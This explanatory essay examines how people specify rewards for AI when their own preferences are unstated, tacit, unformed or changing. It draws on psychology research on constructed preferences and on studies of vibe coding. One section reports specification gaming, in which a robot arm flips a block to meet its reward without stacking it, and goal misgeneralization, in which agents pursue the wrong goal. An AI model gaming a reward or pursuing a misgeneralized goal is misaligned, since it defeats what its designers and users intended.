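# Specifying rewards for AI when people do not yet know what they want

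## What is a reward, and in what ways can a person fail to know what they want?

Reward specification means stating what an AI system should aim for. People do this by writing code, describing the goal in words, pointing to examples, or rating what the system produces. People often ask for things they could not have described in advance, and on some points they have no preference until they see the options. A person in that position cannot write a correct specification, however careful they are. But much of the research assumes that the person has a goal and struggles only to communicate it.

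The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries something, receives a number, and adjusts to receive higher numbers in future. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and developers train or build the system to make that number large. According to the textbook account in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the user must define rewards that encourage the behaviour they want.

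### Winning at chess and speaking at a wedding

The reward for chess is easy to specify. Leaving draws aside, *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) assigns 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one, and 0 to every other position. Keeping the queen earns no reward, because a player values the queen only as a means to winning. The rule doesn't need to include advice about good play, and anyone who knows chess can check that it is right.

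Suppose a man asks an AI system to draft a good speech for him to give at his sister's wedding. A rule that counts seconds of laughter would favour jokes at the groom's expense, and a rule that counts tears would favour long passages about dead grandparents. He could add the two counts together, but then he has to decide how many laughs make up for one tear, and he has never thought about it. Van Roy says rewards are hard to write outside games like chess because there may be infinitely many situations to value, and conveying all those values takes too much time and thought. That is true of speeches too, but the brother also can't convey values he does not yet have, however patient he is.

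It is also unclear whether every goal fits into a reward function. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but neither confirms nor refutes it. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), expressing a goal as a reward leaves no room for incomparable options, which a person cannot rank against each other.

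The brother can easily run into this if he has a funny draft and a tender one and cannot choose between them. A reward function must give one draft a higher number or give both the same number. The same number would mean that he is indifferent, so even a tiny improvement to the funny draft, such as correcting a misspelled name, should make him prefer it. In practice he corrects the name and still cannot choose, so he was not indifferent. He had no ranking of the two drafts, and a pair of numbers cannot represent the lack of a ranking.

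### How today's systems get their goals

Developers give current AI systems goals mainly through written instructions, ratings, tests and checklists, often combining them. They do not write a rule by hand for every kind of speech.

Written instructions are the most visible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that users often set goals in ordinary language for AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools such as web browsers. The brother types "funny but warm, five minutes".

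Developers use ratings earlier, during training. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a model that predicts their choices by giving each output a number. This reward model is a learned substitute for a reward function. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture, explains that developers use comparisons when there is no correct answer, as with two poems about an optimistic goldfish. He also warns that the single number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste.

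Rewards can have a firmer basis in mathematics and programming, where the system earns the reward only if its answer matches the known answer or its program passes the tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this method depends on a right answer that a program can verify. A wedding speech, for example, has no such answer, so the method cannot score it.

Checklists are an attempt to get some of that firmness back, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) presents them as a way to extend reward training to tasks without a checkable answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each request its own list of criteria, each with a weight *w*. A second language model reads the response and decides for each criterion whether the response meets it (*c* = 1) or not (*c* = 0). The reward is the share of the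 total weight that the response has earned:

*r* = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

A pass-or-fail test is the same formula with one item on the list. Gunjal and colleagues use weights of 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A list for the wedding might require that the speech names both partners (essential), lasts under five minutes (important), includes a story the guests have not heard (optional) and does not mention the sister's first marriage (pitfall). A draft that meets every item except the story earns 2.6 out of 2.9, or about 0.90. If the story was the one thing the speech needed to be good, that score is far too high, and the error cannot be detected from the formula.

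Someone or something has to know what belongs on the list. Gunjal and colleagues worked on medical and scientific questions and had a language model use reference answers to write 7 to 20 items for each question. They tested one set of trained systems on part of HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with grading checklists written by physicians. Training on lists that drew on reference answers gave a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for lists that a model wrote without them and 34.8% for lists that people wrote. In their main experiments, a fixed, generic list did worse than lists specific to each question. The method seems to do best where a good answer already exists and someone can derive the criteria from it, but the brother has no reference speech to work from.

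These routes draw on two kinds of evidence. A stated preference is what a person says or types that they want, such as the brother's instruction or a checklist he writes himself. A revealed preference is what a person's choices, ratings or behaviour suggest they want. Neither is the preference itself. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference are different things. For example, the brother picks the shorter draft because it is midnight and he wants to go to bed.

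### Four ways of not knowing

"I don't know what I want" can mean at least four things, and all of them may be true of the brother at once, for different parts of the speech.

He knows that nobody should mention his sister's first marriage, but he did not type it. This is an unstated preference, one he could say but has not, and the remedy is to ask, "Is there anything I should leave out?" *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) observes that people seldom recall or spell out every relevant preference at the start. Showing him drafts would be a poor substitute for asking, because a draft that happens to omit the marriage gives him no reason to bring it up, and the next draft may include it.

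His preference about tone, by contrast, is tacit, meaning that he would recognise the right tone on seeing it but cannot describe it beforehand. When asked what tone he wants, he says "not too soppy", which rules out very little, but when he hears two openings he picks one at once. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar, invented example. A user asks for a personal essay, finds the draft wrong without knowing why, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks which unique tone, and the user has no answer. An emotional draft then feels like too much, and a toned-down one feels too distant. After several more turns, the user arrives at an essay that is restrained in feeling but still personally revealing. The clarifying question didn't help because the user had no words for the answer, but the emotional and toned-down drafts did, even though both were wrong.

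The brother has not considered whether the speech should mention their father, who died two years ago. His preference is unformed, and he will form it only by seeing the options. Psychologists have evidence that many preferences form this way, at the moment people are asked. It helps to explore by reading several drafts that handle the father differently, thinking about how their mother would take each, and allowing a little time. A single draft would be enough to test the tone, but it can mislead him here. If he reads a moving paragraph about his father, likes it and keeps it, his new preference depends a good deal on which draft came first. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence when users start with no direction at all, but they leave that case out of their model. Their simulated users already lean towards something and then discover it, so what the paper calls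 unformed intents are closer to tacit preferences.

Sometimes people don't know what they want because they don't know enough about the options. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a person buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, and cannot say what depth they want until somebody explains what it does. They tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price or neckline, a participant could answer a question directly, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

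The study was small and counted any written answer as a success, so it shows that people had something to say afterwards but not whether they would stand by it. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for every participant. Some shoppers could answer outright about a feature that others needed to see, so a designer cannot decide in advance which questions to ask and which to illustrate.

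What a person wants can also change. In March the brother wanted jokes. In May he hears a string of jokes fall flat at a friend's wedding, and now he wants a plain four-minute speech. His answers in March were true when he gave them. Asking, showing and exploring all record what he wants at the time, so the only remedy is to check again before the day of the speech. Checking again does little for the other conditions, though, because if he shrugged when first asked about tone, he will shrug again.

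Saracay et al. and Kim et al. both assume that a preference does not change once formed, and list this among their models' simplifications. But Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling, which is a problem for developers who collect a judgement once and train on it repeatedly.

### Loopholes and mislearned goals

Two better-known problems can produce the same disappointment. DeepMind researchers, as summarised by Analytics India Magazine, distinguish between a designer's wishes, the blueprint that engineers build to, and the system's actual behaviour. One problem is a gap between the wishes and the blueprint, and the other is a gap between the blueprint and the behaviour.

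When the reward that designers specify doesn't fully capture what they want, a system may exploit a loophole. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. The designers knew exactly what they wanted to see, and they could have written a fuller rule. Krakovna and colleagues give one that also requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

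A system can learn a different goal from the one its reward expressed, even when the reward is specified correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced that bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new bot too, and its score became increasingly negative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a simpler case, in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level instead.

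Both diagnoses compare what happened with an intended goal, but the brother has no intended goal concerning his father. A draft that mentions the father doesn't exploit a loophole or show a fault in training, because the gap is in the brother's own wishes. The problems can still make each other worse. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a stronger learning algorithm can find solutions far from the intended one after only a slight error in the specification, and there is little to base a specification on when the user has never settled the point. They also suggest learning the reward from human feedback, since people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to specify it. This works well for a tacit preference, but when the preference is unformed, the person's judgement of the outcome is as unsettled as their specification was.

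Van Roy retells the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. Van Roy suggests that a more careful genie would have asked Midas whether he really wanted even his food to turn to gold. Asking would have been enough, because Midas had a firm view about food and had failed to mention it. The brother has no such view about his father. If the system asks him, he will probably answer anyway, and his answer will look the same on the screen as a preference he has held for years.

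## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

Suppose the AI system asks the brother whether his speech should mention his father, and he types "yes, briefly". The standard economic account assumes that people can rank any two options and will choose the higher one, so on that account he is reporting a preference he already had. Many psychologists would say that he may have formed the preference when he was asked, from whatever the question brought to mind. They call this a constructed preference, and the wording of the question and the available options help to shape it.

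The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff treated the disagreement as a matter of degree in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). Elicitation means any procedure for finding out what a person wants. At one end of Fischhoff's range, people already have an answer to any question they might be asked. At the other end, they have only a few basic values, such as wanting their family to be happy, and must work out any more specific views from these. These people can answer sincerely, but a different wording may start their reasoning in a different place and lead to a different answer.

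Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) illustrates three views of preference with a story about baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic agrees with the third, that preferences are formed when people are asked, for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgical treatments. His main evidence comes from testing procedure invariance, the requirement that two equivalent methods of asking should agree about which of two options a person prefers, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale agree about which of two objects is heavier.

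### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two bets pay almost exactly the same:

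safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

After about an hour of other work, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A student who would rather play the safe bet should want more money for it than for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

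Carelessness does not explain these reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that random slips would produce reversals in both directions about equally often, but students chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

Their explanation is that people approach the two tasks differently. Someone pricing a bet starts with the amount to win and lowers it to allow for the odds, but usually not by enough. As a result, people overprice an unlikely $16 much more than a near-certain $4. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting number and can compare the odds directly. One student said he had looked at the odds when choosing but not when pricing.

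Lichtenstein and Slovic then tested 14 students individually, with a roulette wheel and real winnings. Each student made every decision three times and heard their earlier answers before the third. Six still reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who preferred to play the safe bet but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein showed him how he could lose points this way. He would pay her 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet he liked better, and then sell her the safe bet for 401. He would end up with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could start again. The student saw the problem at once. Pricing the long shot below 400 would have solved it, but he said that would not be right, because the bet was worth more than that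 to him. He also wouldn't agree that he would be happier playing the long shot. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after seeing this trick, and two refused to change anything.

Slovic recounts how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections to preference reversals, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, and designed experiments to discredit the finding. Their experiments still produced the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, had already found them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. In one typical pair of bets, 87% of the patrons who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

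A reversal could mean that people's preferences are circular, or that people value the same bet differently when choosing than when pricing. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested which explanation was right by adding a fixed sum of cash for people to compare with each bet. By Slovic's account, only 10% of the reversals involved circular preferences. The other 90% came from the difference between choosing and pricing, a failure of procedure invariance, and the most common cause by far was overpricing the long shot. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two, which are harder to price, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

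The effect also occurs outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose an expensive road safety programme over a cheaper one that saved fewer lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the expensive programme. People who are choosing seem to rely on the most important feature, since "it saves more lives" is easy to defend, whereas filling in a figure makes them think about how much of one feature they would trade for the other. The brother could show the same inconsistency if he picks the tender draft over the funny one and then gives the funny one a higher mark out of ten.

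### A price from a random number

An irrelevant number can also affect how much people are willing to pay for something. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew their answers could lead to a real purchase. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

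This kind of starting number is called an anchor. Because the students may not have known much about keyboards, Ariely and colleagues also tested something people could sample in full, an unpleasant noise played over headphones. After people heard it, the researchers asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents, then asked how much they would want to be paid. People who had been asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those who had been asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. The gap did not close over nine rounds.

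The answers were orderly in other ways. Everyone wanted more money for longer noises, and in the product experiment more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one. In another experiment with 90 students, the anchor changed the price of the noise but not its place in a ranking of annoyances such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. These students seem to have known how much they disliked the noise compared with other nuisances, but they did not know what that dislike was worth in dollars. The brother is in a similar position when he tries to say how many laughs make up for one tear, and a reward function requires that kind of number.

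Early answers also affected later ones. Ariely and colleagues played 44 students three different noises and mentioned prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising order for some students and falling order for others. For the last noise, the rising group asked for 45 cents on average after hearing "90 cents", while the falling group asked for 63 after hearing "10 cents". The first price therefore affected their answers more than the latest one, even though it was for a different noise. A first draft might similarly set the standard for later drafts, though pricing a noise is very different from judging a paragraph about a dead father.

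Sometimes people are unsure even whether an experience is good or bad. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes an experiment involving a poetry reading by a professor. The researchers asked some students whether they would pay to attend and others whether they would attend if paid. When both groups then heard that the reading was free, about a third of the first group wanted to go, compared with fewer than one in ten of the second.

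Not everyone has been able to reproduce the results on prices. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), asked 79 students for selling prices and 78 for buying prices, using similar goods and computer-generated random numbers. They found correlations between anchor and price of −0.11 to 0.21 for selling prices and close to zero for buying prices, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. They found no effect on lottery prices. Another team reported that it could not reproduce the noise result, but Uri, Joe and Leif, in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), argued that the team had misread the new data, and that these agreed entirely with the old.

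Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tested anchoring again with new experiments on 392 students and a pooled analysis of earlier data. They found a clear effect on what people would pay, near the middle of the range reported by earlier studies. Neither the source of the random number nor the classroom setting explained why results differed so much. It did matter whether the anchors fell among the prices people might plausibly give, which suggests that a person has a rough range in mind and the anchor shifts their answer within it. Yoon and colleagues also note that field experiments with real purchases have found weak effects or none. Anchoring of prices is probably real, but the threefold differences in the original study are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

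### How a question could produce a preference

In *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory to explain why people usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. The theory attributes the difference to the order in which people think of reasons, whereas the common explanation is that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases.

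Suppose one person owns a mug and another is considering buying it. Both ask themselves, perhaps without noticing, why they would want the mug and why they would not. The owner starts with reasons to have it, and the buyer starts with reasons to do without it. Each thinks of more reasons in answer to the first question, and those reasons make it harder to think of any on the other side. Each then sets a price based on the reasons they have collected, so the owner's price is higher.

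Researchers test this by having people list their thoughts as they decide. They number the thoughts in order and take the median position of those that raise the value and of those that lower it. With *n* thoughts in all, the score is:

score = 2 × (median position of lowering thoughts − median position of raising thoughts) / *n*

If someone lists two reasons to want the mug and then two reasons not to, the median positions are 1.5 and 3.5, and the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1. The opposite order gives −1. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so both groups tended to list reasons to want the mug first, but the tendency was stronger among sellers.

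The order of people's thoughts might correlate with the prices they name without causing them, so the more important test was to change the order. When the researchers told sellers to start with reasons against owning the object and buyers to start with reasons in favour, the gap between their prices shrank or disappeared. This is good evidence that order affects prices, at least for everyday objects, but weaker evidence about how people think when nobody has asked them to list their reasons. If the theory also applies to speeches, the brother could answer "Shall I include your father?" differently from "Shall I leave your father out?", because each question brings different reasons to mind first.

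### Can people explain what they like?

If the brother could say why he preferred one draft, a system could apply his reason to the next. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave reason to doubt that he could in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and when the researchers asked whether position might have had an effect, nearly all said no.

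Looking for reasons for a preference can also change it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste strawberry jams that experts had already rated. The ratings of students who simply tasted and judged correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler propose that people come up with reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their liking to match.

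However, people who really do prefer lumpy jam are not mistaken when they disagree with experts. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better measure by testing whether people stayed happy with their choice. They let students choose a poster to take home, and some weeks later the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than those who had just chosen. This counts against the idea that the analysis had uncovered what they wanted all along. It also suggests that asking the brother to justify each choice of draft could make his choices worse.

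In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials used a conjuror's trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials, or about a quarter counting those who later said that something had seemed wrong. The rest explained why they had chosen a face they had just turned down. Some praised details, such as earrings, that the face they had really chosen did not have. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

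The same group later repeated the experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket, and shoppers missed most of the swaps. Even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), people who had accepted a swapped face as their choice tended to choose it when they saw the pair again, so the swap affected their later choice.

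The original preference may still have existed. A person may lean slightly towards one face, forget which it was, and trust the experimenter. The faces were also fairly well matched and nothing depended on the answer, whereas almost anyone would notice a swap in a choice as important as a house or a spouse. But the swaps do show that a fluent and sincere explanation is poor evidence of an underlying preference. If the brother types "I like this one because it's more personal", he may have found the reason only after making the choice.

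### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

In all of these experiments the person could taste the jam or hear the noise before answering. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices where that is impossible. Her main example is deciding whether to have a first child. A rational choice is supposed to compare how good each outcome would be for the person choosing. But much of the value of being a parent lies in what it is like, and Paul argues that nobody can know that before becoming one. Having a child may also change what the person cares about. Someone who now puts travel first may later care very little about it, and it is unclear whether the choice should satisfy their current preferences or their later ones.

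Richard Pettigrew and other philosophers reply that people can handle this uncertainty as they handle other kinds. I may not know how much I would value being a parent, but I can ask people like me who have children and work out how likely each result is. Suppose 70% of them put the value at +10 and 30% put it at −5. I can then calculate the expected value, 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, without imagining the experience, and compare it with the value of staying childless.

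Paul answers that someone who decides in this way has handed a very personal choice over to other people's averages. She suggests asking instead whether one wants to find out what the new life is like and who one would become. Pettigrew's reply seems to deal with the uncertainty, provided that the other people are similar enough. It helps less with the change in what a person cares about, because the averages don't show how much weight to give to today's values and how much to tomorrow's. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to past, present and future values, but each person must still decide how much. For choices like these, asking more carefully will not reveal a settled preference, because the person can't have one yet.

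### The case that preferences are already there

Charles Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversals in 1979, argued in the 1990s that people do have consistent preferences but need practice to discover them. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people's first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, they learn how the task works and what they want from it, and their choices become stable. If so, the psychologists' experiments mostly recorded mistakes that people make when they are new to a task.

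There is some support for the view that people have preferences before they are asked. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) finally eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people who lose money whenever their answers conflict will soon make their answers consistent, whether or not they have discovered what they prefer.

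A fairer test is whether people who start with different values end up with the same one. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which 53 students, in groups of six to eight, competed to be paid for listening to the noise. Some groups had begun with a question about 10 cents and others with a question about a dollar. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, as Plott would predict, but the groups did not move towards each other. Students earned an average of 59 cents per noise in the groups that had started high and 8 cents in those that had started low. Their values had settled at a level that came from the experimenter's first question. Nine rounds in one afternoon may not be enough practice, so Plott could still be right about everyday purchases like bread or milk, which people have made thousands of times. But the brother will give only one wedding speech, so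 he won't get that practice.

Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, raises a different objection in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He accepts that wording and context affect what people choose. But he points out that many of the experiments rely on difficult tasks, such as putting an absolute value on a product or trading one feature against another, and that people who find a question difficult will use whatever reference point is available. He argues that people can also have inherent preferences, which are lasting dispositions to like some things and dislike others. These may stay dormant until people encounter the right thing, and a person can be disposed to love a product that nobody has invented yet.

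It is hard to test for a disposition that shows only when a person encounters something, because the encounter might have created the liking. Still, Simonson's view fits much of the evidence better than the idea that people make up all their preferences on the spot. Anchors changed how much students would pay for wine, but almost none of the students came to prefer the worse bottle. Simonson's view also accounts for tacit preferences like the brother's about tone. The brother chose quickly between two openings, and the simplest explanation is that he already had a taste in openings.

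### Which questions have an answer waiting?

According to Fischhoff, people are more likely to have a settled value on an issue when they have met it before, have lived with the consequences, have had a reason to think about it, and don't have to weigh many different considerations. By that standard, people probably have stable preferences about the food they eat every week, the colleagues they like working with and the things they can't stand. The brother's wish to keep quiet about his sister's first marriage is stable too, since he would give the same answer however he was asked. Simple rankings of similar things, such as the better and worse wine, also seem fairly stable if the difference is large enough to notice.

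People probably don't have stable preferences about exact amounts, such as the price of an annoying noise or how much weight a checklist should give to warmth compared with brevity. They probably also lack stable preferences about trade-offs they have never had to make, such as cleaner air against a better computer, and about unfamiliar choices they will face only once. They may still have firm values that bear on these questions. The brother loves his father and does not want to make his mother cry in front of eighty guests, and he may have felt both for years without having to choose between them.

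## Why does software made by vibe coding disappoint the people who asked for it?

People now order software much as the brother ordered his speech. They describe it to an AI system, look at the result and ask for changes. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named the practice "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post, which Sarkar and Drosos quote in *Vibe coding* (2025). Karpathy accepted every change the AI made without reading it, pasted error messages back in without comment, and let the code grow beyond his understanding. He wrote that this mostly worked.

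The term has since broadened. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 articles, studies and posts published up to September 2026. Many of them use "vibe coding" for any programming in which a person states what they want in ordinary language and a model writes and revises the code. In the stricter sense, closer to Karpathy's, the person also reads little or none of the code and judges the software by how it behaves.

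Vibe coding is already common by some measures. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from software developers who had agreed to share them. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer saved to the project. That share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. These developers are early adopters, and *Where Did the Variability Go?* (2026) cites a much lower figure, about 15% of professional developers.

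### An old difficulty

Software engineers knew long before vibe coding that customers struggle to say what they want. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, wrote in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that the hardest single part of building software is deciding precisely what to build. He distinguished difficulties inherent in the problem from those caused by clumsy tools, and argued that better tools remove only the second kind. He also thought clients could not specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. If Brooks was right, people who use vibe coding no longer have to write the code, but they still have to decide what to build, which is the hardest part.

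William Swartout and Robert Balzer had made a related argument in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982). The accepted method was to finish the specification, the document stating what the software must do, before anyone started building. Their example was a machine that slides packages down branching pipes into bins. The obvious specification is that every package reaches the right bin. But packages slide at different speeds, and two can end up too close together for a switch to turn between them. Some packages will therefore go astray, and someone has to decide what the machine should do with them. The customer has no reason to consider that question until an engineer works out how the switches will behave.

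Barry Boehm, an engineer known for his work on software costs, described a simpler obstacle. Users asked to specify a screen tended to reply that they couldn't say what they wanted, but would know it when they saw it. They had a preference they couldn't put into words, and a picture of the screen would have been enough to bring it out, whereas Swartout and Balzer's customer had no preference about stray packages.

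### Three requirements and twelve decisions

Suppose Ruth wants an app to track household spending with her partner, Tom. She types three requirements: they can both enter what they spend, they can see it by category, and they get a warning when they are close to their budget. The request is reasonable, but the builder still has to make at least a dozen more decisions.

| The builder must decide | Where Ruth stands | Kind of preference |
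|---|---|---|
| When the budget month starts | On the 25th, when they are paid | Unstated |
| Which phones the app runs on | She has an iPhone and Tom has an Android | Unstated |
| Whether to include cash | Yes, because they pay the window cleaner in cash | Unstated |
| Whether rent counts towards the budget | No, because they can't change it | Unstated |
| How finely to divide the categories | "Not too many" | Tacit |
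| How many taps it takes to enter a purchase | "It should be quick" | Tacit |
| What the first screen shows | "Just the main things" | Tacit |
| How the warning is worded | "Nothing naggy" | Tacit |
| Whether each of them sees the other's individual purchases | It has never come up | Unformed |
| Whether a warning goes to both of them or only to the one who is spending | She would have to ask Tom, who hasn't thought about it either | Unformed |
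| Whether they split shared costs equally or in proportion to income | They have always muddled through | Unformed |
| What happens to money left over at the end of the month | She has never had a budget that kept track | Unformed |

Someone else would sort the list differently. A woman whose last relationship ended in arguments about money might have a firm view on splitting costs and could state it right away.

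A program cannot leave most of these decisions blank. The budget month has to start on some day, so if Ruth doesn't mention payday, the model will probably pick the first of the month. She may not notice that anyone made a choice until the warnings arrive at the wrong time, but she can fix that with one sentence. The problem is harder to fix when the app shows her, in the week before her birthday, that Tom has spent £90 at a jeweller's. Now she wants some purchases hidden, but on reflection she isn't sure she wants Tom to have purchases she can't see.

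### Plans that grow during the work

Sarkar and Drosos searched YouTube and Twitch for recordings of people who said they were vibe coding and talked through their work. From 35 recordings they chose five, about eight and a half hours in all, that followed serious projects from start to finish or close to it. In most cases the programmers had a goal before they began, but in every recording their ideas grew beyond what they started with.

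One programmer, building a chat tool for asking questions about a codebase, didn't realize he needed a button to stop an answer partway through until he tested it. Another had decided on the main functions, the technology, the login method and how to charge customers before he wrote anything. The AI still left out a login button and added a box showing a completion rate, which he hadn't asked for and removed. A third, trying to describe a matchmaking feature for a gaming website, asked how the AI could give her what she wanted "if I don't even know?"

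The missing login button was an oversight, since the programmer had already decided that people would log in. The stop button is a better example of a wish that came from using the software, though he may always have been disposed to want one and had no occasion to think of it.

Early versions also affect later ones. Sarkar and Drosos describe another recording in which a user asked an AI for historical exchange rates. He wanted a range of dates but didn't say so, and the AI built a tool that looked up one date at a time, which he found good enough. Later he asked explicitly for a range in another part of the app, and the new code still fetched a single date. He blamed the earlier choice. Sarkar and Drosos call this influence of earlier prompts and outputs "context momentum".

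A person's aims can also change in response to an early draft. In *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding*, Zeng, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 78 students with computer science backgrounds to spend a week building an interactive chart on a subject of their choice. One student wanted to show how American states had voted over time, and started with a coloured map. The agent produced a two-sided bar chart, and the student became more interested in the numbers than in the geography. The agent then suggested recolouring the states that had changed party, and the student decided to compare just two years. The final design put two points for each state on a line whose length showed the swing.

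Zeng and colleagues treat this as a success, and the student did get past an impasse. But it is hard to know whether the student discovered an existing preference for comparing two years or formed one because of the charts the agent happened to draw. A different second chart might have led to a different design that pleased the student just as much.

The evidence from larger samples looks less dramatic. Baumann and colleagues had a language model classify sessions by how the user behaved. It labelled users as "mind changers", who redirect their goals partway through, in only 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions, compared with 8.0% of other sessions. The most common type in vibe-coding sessions, at 36.7%, was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the details.

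This counts against the idea that people who vibe code usually have no goal. It is compatible with what Sarkar and Drosos saw, because a programmer who adds a stop button hasn't redirected the project. Ruth would probably count as a nitpicker too, since she wants a household spending app throughout and what she doesn't know is mostly details. We can't tell from the label whether a user who corrects a detail had it in mind all along.

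### Knowing what you want and lacking the words

When Zeng and colleagues asked their students what had been difficult, the most common answer, from 43.6%, was that the agent misunderstood them and that prompts were hard to write. Another 37.2% said that changing a prompt might improve one thing and cause a new problem elsewhere. These answers don't necessarily mean that the students didn't know what they wanted.

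A study by Sun, Wen and colleagues (2026), *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation*, casts doubt on this reading. They asked 16 people to reproduce finished charts with vibe coding tools, gave them a written description of each, and allowed at least half an hour per chart. Participants couldn't copy the text or take screenshots, but they could look at the target whenever they liked. They didn't have to form a preference, because the researchers had supplied the whole design.

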